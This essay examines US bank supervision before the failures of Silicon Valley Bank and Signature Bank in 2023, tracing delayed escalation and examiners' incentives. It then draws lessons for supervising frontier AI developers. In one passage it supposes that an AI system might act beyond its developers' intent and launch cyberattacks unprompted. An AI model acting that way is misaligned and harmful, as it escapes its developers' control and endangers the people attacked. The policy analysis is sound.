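# Lessons from the 2023 bank failures for regulators of fast-moving AI

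## Bank supervision, the March 2023 failures and the comparison with AI

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of banks by officials who can read a bank's internal records, question its staff and use their own judgment in demanding changes. US state governments began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed in 1863. Three large American banks failed in the spring of 2023. The first, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), collapsed two days after announcing a loss. It had still not resolved a long list of its supervisors' criticisms.

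Some people who work on AI policy want governments to oversee the companies building the most capable AI systems roughly as they oversee banks. SVB is a recent and unusually well documented case of that kind of oversight going wrong.

### Why governments watch banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts the money into loans and bonds that are repaid over years. This works as long as only a few depositors want their cash on any given day. If many withdraw at once, because they fear that others will or that the bank cannot pay, the bank faces a run, which can make it fail when it might otherwise have survived. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, guarantees deposits up to $250,000, so small savers have little reason to join a run. Anything above that limit is uninsured, so its owner can lose money if the bank fails and has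 a strong reason to withdraw early.

Because the guarantee protects savers from losing their money, they will happily fund a bank that takes reckless risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. The Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, discusses this problem alongside the harm that a failing bank does to everyone else. Its hurried asset sales lower the price of the same assets at other banks, and investors pull their money out of banks that merely look similar. If enough of the banking system is in trouble, sound businesses cannot borrow. The failing bank's shareholders bear none of this harm, so they do not take it into account.

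Outsiders are also badly placed to monitor banks themselves. A bank's published accounts may show what share of its assets is in commercial property loans, but not how carefully it checked the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now. Bad loans can perform well for years until a shock arrives. A bank can also expand into a new line of business very quickly, because its main input is money.

### Rules, supervision and enforcement

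A rule is a binding requirement, written in advance, that applies to every firm in a class. The main rules in banking set minimum levels of capital, which is roughly the owners' stake in the bank and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Tarullo explains why rules alone are not enough. An environmental regulator can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure, so nobody could check compliance with a rule that capped it at, say, 1%. Regulators instead use quantities they can observe, such as capital and ready cash, as stand-ins for risk. These can miss some of the risk. For example, officials who write a capital rule for mortgages assume that banks check whether borrowers can pay, so a bank that checks badly can follow the rule while carrying far more risk than the officials expected.

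Bank supervisors do some inspecting for breaches of rules, as building inspectors do, but their distinctive work is to spot dangerous practices that no rule forbids and press the bank to stop. This takes discretion, the freedom to decide whether, when and how to act. Most of what supervisors tell banks has no legal force, but banks usually comply, partly because supervisors could move to enforcement. Enforcement means using legal powers, such as orders and fines, against a bank or its managers.

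Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, and Tarullo thinks this makes it unclear what counts as "supervisory failure". The goal cannot be zero risk, because a bank that took no risk would make no loans. Without a standard, people can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure. With one possible exception, the three banks that failed in 2023 appear to have complied with the capital and other rules that applied to them for most of the years before. Tarullo proposes that supervisors protect the level of safety that the rules were meant to deliver, without quietly raising it.

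### The steps a supervisor can take

For much of its early history the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that oversees national banks, could do little to a misbehaving bank except close it. Closure was too severe for a modest breach, so the OCC often held off, a choice regulators call forbearance. In 1966 Congress gave the banking agencies milder powers, to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and to remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. Supervisors can now move from milder to more severe measures, which they call escalation.

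Bank supervision begins with examination. At the largest banks, a dedicated team works all year, meeting managers, reading internal risk reports and examining particular topics in more depth. Some of these deeper examinations use the same scope at several banks so that examiners can compare the banks.

Supervisors then rate the bank, generally once a year. The main scale is called CAMELS, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. Each part, and the bank as a whole, gets a score from 1 (best) to 5. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rates the parent companies of large banks separately, on a four-step scale from "Broadly Meets Expectations" down to "Deficient-2". A bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers.

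When examiners want a bank to fix a specific problem, they issue a supervisory finding, a written notice that US agencies call a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, which the Federal Reserve said was about three times the number at similar banks.

The next step above findings is an informal agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding that lists what the bank must put right. Staff spent more than seven months developing one for SVB, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The highest step is a formal order, which a bank cannot lawfully ignore. The best-known form is the cease-and-desist order against "unsafe or unsound" practices. If that is not enough, the authorities can revoke the bank's deposit insurance or shut it.

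In practice, supervisors don't always follow the ladder step by step. Examiners can issue many findings without changing a bank's rating, and the agencies have powers outside the ladder. For example, they can refuse to approve a merger, which tends to make a bank focus on its problems.

The rules for milder supervisory actions have also changed since 2023. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule that defines an unsafe or unsound practice for the first time. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a law firm's digest, the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence and must also have done material financial harm, be likely to do so if it continues, or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The OCC (2026) described the rule as putting financial risks ahead of concerns about policies,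 process and paperwork. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Under the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), examiners can raise lesser shortcomings only as nonbinding observations. Several of SVB's 31 findings concerned governance and process, so examiners today might have to issue some of them as nonbinding observations.

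### How three banks failed

SVB held a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so both the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation and the Federal Reserve supervised it. The Federal Reserve also oversaw its parent company. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington writes the rules and designs the supervisory programs, while 12 regional Reserve Banks do the day-to-day work. The Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB, with about 8 people until 2021 and about 20 afterwards. It could issue ratings itself, though in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff first. Any enforcement action against a bank of SVB's size needed the staff's approval.

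The bank specialized in start-ups that depended on venture capital. As venture funding increased, the start-ups deposited the money, and SVB's assets tripled, from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The accounts were large, and by the end of 2022 about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, against 41% at comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

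SVB put much of its depositors' money into government-backed mortgage bonds, most of them with ten years or more to run. The bonds were unlikely to default, but they lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022 because newer bonds paid more interest. SVB had not sold them, so the loss was unrealized, and accounting rules let the bank keep most of its bonds on the books at their original cost. Meanwhile its customers, short of new funding, were spending down their accounts.

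On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9. That evening and the next morning, the bank told its supervisors to expect more than $100 billion in further withdrawals on March 10. It did not have the cash or collateral to cover them, and California regulators closed it that morning and handed it to the FDIC. On March 12, federal officials stepped in to protect SVB's uninsured depositors as well.

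SVB's failure frightened depositors at Signature Bank in New York, and regulators closed that bank the same month. First Republic Bank in San Francisco lasted longer with the help of $30 billion in deposits from 11 major banks, as CBS News reported in *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself*, but regulators closed it later that spring. First Republic, SVB and Signature are the second-, third- and fourth-largest US bank failures. Tarullo calls that ranking a bit misleading because the government rescued much larger banks in 2008.

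Public knowledge of SVB's supervision comes mostly from official reviews, which disagree on some points. Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the first review in about six weeks. The Federal Reserve (2023) warned that they had worked with hindsight and in a hurry, but it also published a large set of normally confidential supervisory documents, so readers can check much of the account. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented early findings from a second review, by the consulting firm Starling Advisory Group. The journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that Starling rejected two of the first review's explanations. It did not blame a 2018 law that loosened oversight of mid-sized banks, and it found no evidence that social media had set off or sped up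 the run. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the findings an attempt to rewrite history. The Federal Reserve did not release Starling's full report at the time, so its claims are harder to assess than the first review's. Both reviews support the conclusion that supervisors had evidence of serious weaknesses well before the run and did too little about them.

### Why people who write about AI turned to banks

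A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One worry about such models is misuse, where a person uses a model for harm, such as developing a weapon. Another is loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. Cyberattacks can involve either, since a criminal can direct a model to break into computers and a model might also do it unprompted.

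Peter Wills argues for applying bank-style supervision to AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. He defines supervision as the power to gather information inside a firm and the discretion to act on it, and he traces both to the oversight of banks. He thinks this approach suits AI because the technology changes too fast for rigid rules and because companies know far more about it than governments do. Many of the gravest risks were also still speculative when he wrote, so supervision would let officials watch closely, build expertise, and clamp down only if the evidence called for it. Officials could also see what the public cannot, including internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company.

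Besides banking, Wills cites aviation, nuclear power and drug safety as precedents. He concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that pay much better than the government does. That would be a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the firms it oversees.

SVB is an awkward case for this argument. Supervisors had both of his ingredients, inside access and broad discretion, and the bank failed even though they had already documented its problems. Tarullo believes that banking needs supervision, but he suspects that supervision will keep failing from time to time, even under agency heads who want it to be tough.

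The lessons from SVB are limited because, as Tarullo himself points out, the public usually sees how a bank was supervised only after it has failed. Nobody publishes a list of the banks that fixed a problem because an examiner complained. Three failures can therefore show how supervision breaks down, but not how often it does or how many other failures it prevented.

The useful lessons for AI concern how supervision works, and they can be put as four questions. Who sees the risk, and does anyone outside the company understand it? Who has the authority to act, and what makes that person use it or hold back? Does a rule written in advance force action, or must an official judge when to act? How fast can any of this happen when the trouble itself takes only a day or two?

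## What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank and when they acted

By the time SVB failed, its supervisors had written down most of what was wrong with it. They had issued 54 findings since 2019. Yet according to the Federal Reserve, they did not lower any of the bank's ratings from 2017 until August 2022. After the first downgrade they planned an enforcement agreement, but it was still a draft when the bank closed.

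Three official reviews reconstruct what happened. Federal Reserve staff published the first in April 2023. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, published *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that September. The law requires the OIG to investigate when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. *Bank Supervision* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers how quickly supervisors escalated their concerns about SVB and Signature.

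Supervisors never grasped how large some of SVB's risks were. They understood others well enough to document them but did not press the bank to fix them.

### The record in dates

The table draws on the Inspector General's chronology and the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. It shows the number of months from when supervisors noticed a problem to the step named in the last column, or to the bank's failure on March 10, 2023, if that step never happened.

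| Problem | When supervisors noticed | Step they took | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding from a few kinds of customer, who could withdraw large sums at short notice | March 2019 | One finding; liquidity rating stayed at 1, the best score, until August 2022 | 41 to the rating cut |
| Breaches of the bank's own limits on interest-rate risk | Exam begun November 2020 | Informal advice; first finding on interest rates in November 2022 | 24 to the finding |
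| Weak technology controls | February 2021 | Told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement, then dropped it | 25, no agreement |
| Poor planning for heavy withdrawals | November 2021 | Six findings; liquidity rating cut to 2 in August 2022 | 9 to the rating cut |
| Weak board and risk management | Late 2021 | Three urgent findings in May 2022; ratings cut in August 2022 | About 9 to the rating cut |
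| Unrealized losses on bonds | June 2022, by analysts in Washington | No finding on the losses | About 9, no finding |
| Too little ready cash in the bank's own stress test | July 2022 | Accepted the bank's label, "operational" | 8, no finding |
| Need for an enforcement agreement on governance and liquidity | July 2022 | Began drafting one | More than 7, still a draft |
| Looser assumptions in the bank's stress test | October 2022 | Left the matter to a review starting in January 2023 | 5, review unfinished |
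| Interest-rate model that predicted gains while income fell | October 2022 | One finding in November 2022; planned rating cut never sent | 1 to the finding |

The 2021 liquidity exam and the 2022 governance exam each led to a letter of findings within about three months. But supervisors took most of a year to cut a rating, and they never delivered an enforcement agreement to the bank.

Most of the 31 findings still open when the bank failed had little to do with why it failed. On the Federal Reserve's published list, about 13 concerned computer systems, data and cybersecurity. Six concerned liquidity, all from one exam. Only one concerned interest rates, and it was about the bank's forecasting model. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 as urgent, and the oldest dated from June 2019.

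The total should still have stood out, since it was about three times the number at similar banks. Even so, supervisors assigned fewer staff to SVB than to its peers through 2021. GAO counted 17 open findings as early as the end of 2019, three of them on liquidity and risk management. It also checked 16 findings in detail and concluded that examiners had clearly told SVB what to fix in each.

Examiners had little guidance on when to move to enforcement. The Federal Reserve's manual listed ten factors to weigh, including the number of open findings, but gave no number at which to act. GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria. Officials replied that specific criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks emerge. In August 2026, Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they were still evaluating the procedures.

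SVB's ratings barely reflected what supervisors had found. Its overall CAMELS score was 2, or satisfactory, every year from 2017 to 2021. On August 17, 2022, supervisors lowered it to 3 and rated the parent company's governance "Deficient-1", the second-worst grade. By definition, a bank rated 3 overall is unlikely to fail. When SVB failed, its scores for liquidity and for sensitivity to market risk were still 2.

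Because of the downgrades, the Board told SVB in September 2022 that it no longer counted as "well managed" and barred it from some kinds of expansion. These restrictions did not address the problems with its bonds or its depositors. The agreement meant to deal with those problems was awaiting another round of review by California's regulator when the bank closed.

### What supervisors did not grasp

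In their March 2019 report, examiners noted that SVB relied on venture capital and private equity firms, whose deposits moved in large and irregular amounts. A year later, they described the deposit base as generally well diversified and again gave liquidity the top score. They missed that customers in the same industry with many of the same investors are likely to withdraw their money at the same time.

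Supervisors' standard measures made the risk in SVB's deposits easier to miss. One was the share of a bank's funding that came from "core" deposits, which exclude large fixed-term deposits and deposits placed through brokers. SVB's deposits were in ordinary business accounts, so the measure counted them as stable. According to the OIG, supervisors also seem to have shared the managers' belief that these customers were loyal. In January 2023, when about 94% of deposits were uninsured, staff discussed SVB's ratings again and did not propose lowering its liquidity rating.

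Supervisors also misjudged SVB's bonds. Unrealized losses on them grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to about $17.7 billion a year later, more than the bank's entire capital of $15.5 billion. In the August 2022 letter that cut SVB's ratings, examiners still counted the bonds as a strength, noting that 64% of the bank's assets were in cash and fixed-income securities, nearly all government-backed. That backing protected SVB against default but not against rising interest rates. In October 2022 supervisors gave SVB's capital the highest grade on the Federal Reserve's scale.

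Analysts at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington had already seen the danger in June 2022, when they wrote a special report on unrealized losses and listed the banks with the highest losses relative to capital. SVB was larger than any bank ranked above it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. However, the team responsible for SVB did not absorb this information.

### What they saw and did not press

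That June the Board's surveillance staff also put SVB's parent company on a watch list, with a warning that a downgrade was likely. The warning came from a program that uses statistical models to spot weakening banks early. The OIG found that SVB's supervisors did not shift their attention to interest rates or the bond losses afterwards. They had considered an in-depth exam of interest-rate risk for 2022 but put it off to 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first, and SVB failed before the exam began.

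From July 1, 2022, a rule required SVB to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test. SVB's reports showed that it did not have enough. Managers called the gap "operational" because the bank owned plenty of bonds but had not set up enough ways to turn them into cash quickly. Supervisors used the same label. They treated only a separate 90-day gap as real, and in August they still wrote that the bank had a "sufficient buffer". By the end of that month, the 30-day gap was about $18 billion.

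The Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that SVB was apparently breaking the rule and that an urgent finding would have been appropriate. Calling the gap "operational" also made it seem less serious than it was. In March 2023 SVB held large amounts of bonds that it could not turn into cash in time. It had pledged little collateral to the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and had not made a test transaction there. The reviewers doubt that better preparation would have saved the bank, but they think it could have made the failure more orderly.

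SVB had a limit on how much of its long-term value it could lose if interest rates moved, and had breached it on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lowered its measured risk by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which did not reduce the actual risk. Managers had raised the idea with supervisors in January, and the supervisors recorded no concern. Over the same months SVB removed the hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, which the OIG thinks should have been a red flag.

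In October 2022 the bank also changed the assumptions in its liquidity test, which cut its estimated 30-day need for cash by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in a review of several large banks that began in January 2023. The review team's early view was that SVB could not justify a more basic assumption, that many customers would wait more than 30 days before withdrawing. Correcting that assumption could have added up to $27 billion to the estimated withdrawals in the first 30 days. The team expected to recommend an urgent finding, but SVB failed before the review was finished.

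Supervisors had also backed down much earlier. In February 2021, after a poor technology exam, they told SVB that they were pursuing an enforcement action and then dropped it, which taught the bank that a threatened action might never come. The Federal Reserve's reviewers reported that staff thought policymakers would not support the action. In the OIG's account, officials consulted their California counterparts and decided to monitor the bank's progress instead.

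The last warning came on February 14, 2023, less than four weeks before SVB failed. Federal Reserve staff briefed the Board of Governors on rising interest rates and used the bank as an example. Their figures showed that SVB's unrealized losses had reached 110% of its capital by the previous autumn. Their proposed next steps included training for examiners and a public information session for bankers.

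### How checking the process hid the risk

Supervisors focused much more on how SVB managed risk than on how much risk it had taken. In the 2021 liquidity exam, for example, examiners assessed the bank's practices separately from the cash and bonds it held. They could therefore find that its stress test used inappropriate assumptions and still conclude that SVB had enough liquidity. The Federal Reserve's reviewers pointed out that it is difficult to tell whether a bank has enough liquidity without an acceptable stress test.

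In November 2022 examiners told SVB that its interest rate model was unreliable and had given a false sense of safety. They asked the bank to correct the model but did not require it to reduce the exposure that the model had failed to show.

People the OIG interviewed said that Federal Reserve supervisors of regional banks tended to focus on financial results and give less weight to weak controls, while supervisors of large banks did the reverse. When SVB was growing fast, its regional-bank supervisors gave more weight to its good profits than to its poor controls. Later, when its finances were getting worse, its large-bank supervisors were focused on its controls.

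A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared this style of supervision to management consulting and argued that supervisors already had considerable powers but needed to aim them at the core financial risks. This goes a little too far if it implies that process doesn't matter, because the Federal Reserve's reviewers traced the failure largely to the bank's board and managers, whose weaknesses the governance exam had correctly identified. But fixing a risk committee takes many months, and SVB's losses were growing too quickly for that. A regulator of AI companies could make a similar mistake. It might check that a developer has a good safety framework, meaning published commitments on which risks require which safeguards, without finding out how dangerous the developer's models are.

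### How a stricter tier delayed scrutiny

The Federal Reserve supervises larger banks more closely. Until 2021 SVB was in the regional group, for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. In 2018 the Board had raised that group's upper limit from $50 billion. The Federal Reserve estimated that this change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

Regional examiners used a computer model to plan their time. Several officials told the OIG that it had been designed for small community banks. For 2020 it recommended 50 hours on SVB's liquidity and 2,880 on its loans. Examiners spent more hours overall than the model recommended, but the total kept falling as the bank grew. Scheduled hours dropped by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because the Federal Reserve cancelled five planned exams of SVB during the pandemic, when the bank's technology customers seemed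 less exposed than hotels and restaurants.

SVB eventually got much more attention after it moved to the large-bank group. Examiners spent 24,719 hours on it in 2022, more than three times as many as in 2019. But supervision lagged during the move. SVB's assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, so the change was clearly coming, but staff avoided asking more of the bank in advance because they did not want to seem to be applying large-bank standards early. The San Francisco Reserve Bank asked for 12 more people in March 2021 and did not have its full team until August 2022. In the 14 months after SVB officially changed groups, its assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

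The outgoing team's ratings also slowed the new team. The regional examiners had rated SVB satisfactory in May 2021. That autumn the new examiners found basic weaknesses and proposed lower ratings. After discussions with Board staff, they postponed the ratings by six months to gather more evidence, partly because the earlier ratings were so recent. Board staff rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Effective" for 2021 and "Strong" for 2022, and in 2022 they praised how it had handled SVB's move between the two teams.

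### Fifteen years of the same bet

The official reviews concentrate on SVB's last few years. In *Failure of SVB Oversight* (2026), Eric Rosengren, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, and Niccolo Comati argue that the problem was much older. They follow SVB from 2008, when it passed $10 billion in assets and joined the regional group.

In 2009, SVB was already making the bet that later destroyed it, investing uninsured deposits in securities. It had $12.8 billion in assets, including only $4.5 billion in loans and an equal amount in securities. About half of its funding came from business accounts that paid no interest and were mostly uninsured. By 2012, securities were 55% of its assets. For the ten years before the failure, its share of uninsured deposits was close to the 99th percentile and its share of securities was at the 95th among banks with $10 billion to $250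 billion in assets. The bet was very profitable as long as interest rates stayed low.

They conclude that American supervisors act forcefully when losses appear but do little when a bank takes on the risk that leads to them. They list several missed chances. In 2014 SVB moved $5.4 billion of bonds into an accounting category where falls in price would not affect its reported capital. That would have been a good time to ask what the bank would do if rates rose. In 2021 SVB applied to buy Boston Private, which also relied on large uninsured deposits. The Board could have required a thorough liquidity stress test before approving the purchase that June. By 2022 SVB could reduce its risk only by selling bonds at a loss.

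The Federal Reserve's reviewers attributed Silicon Valley Bank's satisfactory management rating of May 2021 partly to its strong profits and lack of losses, and called this approach to rating the bank backward-looking.

It is less clear that earlier action was realistic. A supervisor who had told SVB to change course in 2012 would have looked wrong for ten years while its shareholders did very well. Extreme numbers also do not reliably predict failure. Rosengren and Comati rank banks by uninsured deposits and by bonds in the sheltered accounting category, in late 2022 and in 2025, and many of the same banks appear in both years' rankings. They take this as a sign that the danger persists, but it also means that many banks with extreme numbers on one measure survived the years in between. No bank in 2025 had SVB's combination of the two, and that combination is probably a better warning sign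 than either measure alone. Supervisory files from before 2017 are mostly confidential, so Rosengren and Comati have to infer much of what examiners did in the earlier years.

### Signature Bank

Signature had a different federal supervisor, the FDIC, but much the same thing happened there. Its assets grew by 134% between 2019 and 2021, and it too relied heavily on uninsured deposits. GAO examined 69 concerns that the FDIC had raised with the bank since 2018 and found that examiners had clearly described the problem in every one. Yet Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) quotes GAO's finding that the FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed.

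The FDIC blamed staff shortages. Its New York office could not fill the team assigned to Signature, so examiners finished some reviews late and never did others, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Supervisors may have missed some problems, as well as not pushing for fixes to those they had found.

In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider escalating any serious finding that a bank had repeated or left uncorrected by the end of an exam cycle. GAO calculated that this instruction would have required them to consider escalation at Signature as early as 2019, but not to escalate.

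### How much of this is hindsight

All three reviews examined banks that had already failed, so the reviewers knew which warnings had mattered and could pick them out from a much larger number. The OIG acknowledges that its criticisms have the benefit of hindsight.

Parts of the record do not depend on hindsight. SVB was apparently breaking the liquidity rule from July 2022, and examiners had proposed lower ratings in the autumn of 2021. On December 1, 2022, SVB's supervisory team warned senior officials that liquidity would be the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. The team noted that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that selling bonds to cover unexpected withdrawals would mean heavy losses. A little over three months later, SVB sold bonds at a loss, and the run began the next day. Comparing SVB with similar banks also helps, because those banks were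 not chosen for having failed. The comparison is imperfect, since a new and larger team examining a bank that has just moved up a tier will probably find more to criticize.

The claim that firmer action would have saved the bank relies more on hindsight. GAO thinks that timely escalation could have helped prevent the failures, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers concede that it is hard to separate causes using a single event. If supervisors had pressed harder in mid-2022, SVB might have sold bonds at a loss or raised new capital, the same two steps that frightened its depositors when it announced them in March 2023. The bank would have had more time and smaller losses in 2022, so the outcome might have been better, but nobody can be sure.

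The reviewers' views also affected how they explained the delays. The Federal Reserve's staff partly blamed looser policy after 2018. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the OIG criticized the supervisors more harshly and did not blame a less assertive culture.

An earlier Inspector General's study, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found a similar pattern at banks that failed between 2009 and 2011. Many examiners had identified the key risks at those banks, but in many cases they decided to act only when it was too late to reverse the decline. That study, too, looked only at failures, but it makes SVB harder to treat as a one-off mistake by one team in San Francisco.

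## Why regulators who see a risk delay acting on it

Supervisors were slow to act on SVB for years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties, so the failings of one set of officials probably don't explain the delay. Tarullo, who served on the Federal Reserve Board from 2009 to 2017, looks instead at who puts pressure on supervisors, how much of their work their superiors can see, and what happens to their careers when they press a case.

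### Few people want strictness in good times

Most regulators hear from opposing sides, such as employers and workers on workplace safety, or factories and their neighbors on pollution. But while the economy is growing, hardly anyone wants banks to lend less. Borrowers want credit now, the FDIC protects small savers, and the next crisis may be years away. Even legislators who usually favor regulation may oppose limits on bank lending.

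In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. That September, members of Congress from both parties complained at a hearing that the guidance would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Timothy Long, the OCC's chief examiner, told the New York Times in 2009 that it is hard to tell people to stop lending at the height of a boom.

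Tarullo argues that regulators should not give up strict supervision just because voters don't want it, since the same voters are furious after a crisis, especially when the government rescues banks or wealthy depositors. He compares this to inflation, which people tend to ignore until it arrives. In his view, Congress gave the banking agencies their own funding and some protection from political control partly to guard against its own future wish for leniency.

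He also cites a 2026 study by Mehdi Beyhaghi and colleagues, who used confidential supervisory data and found that examiners grow stricter after stress and more lenient during expansions. That fits his account but doesn't prove politics is the cause. Examiners may also be more lenient in a boom because loans are performing well and they see less to worry about.

### Banks report harshness, and nobody reports leniency

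A bank that thinks its supervisors are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but the public has almost no way of knowing when supervisors are too lenient. People living near a factory may notice pollution quickly, while a flaw in a bank's risk model may cause no visible harm until a market falls years later.

Bank analysts knew about SVB's bond losses. But investors had no particular reason to take their worries to the regulators, and the large depositors who had the most to lose seem to have paid little attention until March 2023.

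Even senior officials inside an agency, who can read confidential files, cannot easily tell what an examiner failed to notice. They will hear about an examiner who is too demanding, because the bank will tell them. So an examiner is much more likely to draw criticism for doing too much than for doing too little, at least until a bank fails.

### How leaders slow their own staff

Agency leaders who want lighter supervision can make enforcement harder to start. For example, they can require staff to show a more immediate threat to a bank's capital, or that a bad practice has continued for a long time. Changing a rule requires public notice, but raising the burden of proof inside an agency doesn't. Tarullo calls this stealth deregulation. Based on the Inspector General's report, he thinks something like it happened at SVB.

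A higher bar for supervisors to act can be reasonable, and Tarullo accepts that examiners sometimes make petty demands, but he thinks the changes since 2025 go too far. Under the Federal Reserve's revised ratings for large banks, a bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are rated "deficient". SVB lost that status in 2022 partly because of its governance, while its capital still had the top grade.

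Leaders who want strict supervision can also cause delay, and Tarullo considers this the least appreciated cause. They read reports on many banks, notice a danger such as a fast-growing type of loan, and add it to a list of priorities for examiners. Over time the list gets longer, and managers check that examiners have covered every item. An examiner who skips an item to pursue something odd at the bank she supervises cannot defend herself by saying she covered the list if something goes wrong later. She may also have to seek approval for a case that nobody asked for.

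The list directs attention to dangers that the leaders already know about. This leaves less time to look for new ones, which is the main reason to have supervisors. The list can also produce trivial findings, because examiners want to show that they looked. A bank can then receive too many demands about small matters and too few about the problem that might destroy it.

Tarullo thinks SVB fits this pattern. But the official reviews include very little about what supervisors said to one another, so his explanation is based largely on reasoning about incentives and on conversations with supervisors.

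### What acting costs the official

An examiner depends on her superiors for promotions, bonuses and good assignments. If they reject her case against a bank, she loses influence among her colleagues, and the bank may ignore her next demand if it finds out. Tarullo says that examiners therefore avoid subjects their leaders dislike, and sometimes subjects their leaders haven't mentioned.

Examiners may not be tough on a bank even though its failure would hurt their reputations too. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, though he admits the exercise is unscientific. They generally reply that any given failure is unlikely and far off, while the penalty for ignoring their leadership's priorities is immediate.

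An official's interests can conflict with the public's, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and a formal order would cut that to 1%. The examiner expects to oversee the bank for three years. Over that time, the order would lower the chance of failure from about 5.9% to about 3.0%.

Pushing for the order would cost the examiner the equivalent of $20,000 in lost bonuses, slower promotion and months of argument. If the bank failed while she was in charge, she would lose the equivalent of $500,000. The order would cost the bank and its borrowers $30 million, and the bank's failure would cost the public $10 billion.

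| | Certain cost of pushing | Cost if the bank fails | Expected saving over three years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | $20,000 | $500,000 | about $14,600 | loses about $5,400 |
| Public | $30 million | $10 billion | about $291 million | gains about $261 million |

With these figures, the examiner benefits from pushing for the order only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 4 percentage points ($20,000 divided by $500,000), while the public benefits if it lowers the chance by more than 0.3 points. If the reduction is between 0.3 and 4 points, waiting is better for her but worse for everyone else. Waiting will also usually look like good judgment afterwards, because the bank has about a 94% chance of surviving the three years without an order.

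The result depends on the numbers. If she expected to stay for five years, she would gain by pushing for the order, because it would lower the chance of failure on her watch by 4.7 percentage points. If the order cost borrowers $500 million, waiting would be better for the public as well as for her. The example also assumes her superiors approve the order. If she thinks they might refuse, pushing looks even worse to her, because she could bear the burden and get nothing for it.

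### Kane's account of forbearance

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the economist Edward Kane gave an influential account of regulatory delay. Many savings and loans, which took deposits and made home loans, had become insolvent, meaning they owed more than they owned. Regulators let them stay open while their losses grew. The owners of an insolvent lender have little left to lose, so they may take large risks in the hope of recovering, and the deposit insurer pays if the risks go wrong. The delays raised the cost to taxpayers.

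In Kane's account, officials delayed closing a lender because doing so would make them look like failed regulators. They hoped for better-paid jobs after leaving government, so they had an incentive to leave the problem to a successor.

Tarullo thinks Kane's account was a useful start but has several doubts. Kane described how Congress pressed regulators not to close lenders, and he acknowledged that officials may have recognized the danger late. His account also doesn't separate agency heads, who know roughly when they will leave, from examiners, many of whom may never have wanted a job in banking and could not have overruled their superiors anyway. And because it is about lenders that are already insolvent, it does little to explain leniency toward a bank that looks healthy, as SVB did for most of its last decade.

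Congress has also changed the incentives since then. Under a 1991 law, an inspector general reviews each costly failure and usually blames supervisors. If supervisors mainly feared public embarrassment, they should now be tougher. The delay at SVB also differed from the one Kane described. Regulators closed the bank the day after the run began, and the costly delay came earlier, when they could still have used milder measures.

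### Do supervisors go easy on future employers?

In 2014, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied job moves between regulators and the private sector to test whether supervisors are lenient because they want banks to hire them. Tarullo reports their conclusion that favors did not drive these moves, and that banks hired former regulators for their expertise when enforcement became more intense or took new forms. Tarullo adds that a bank has good reason to prefer a rigorous analyst to a pushover.

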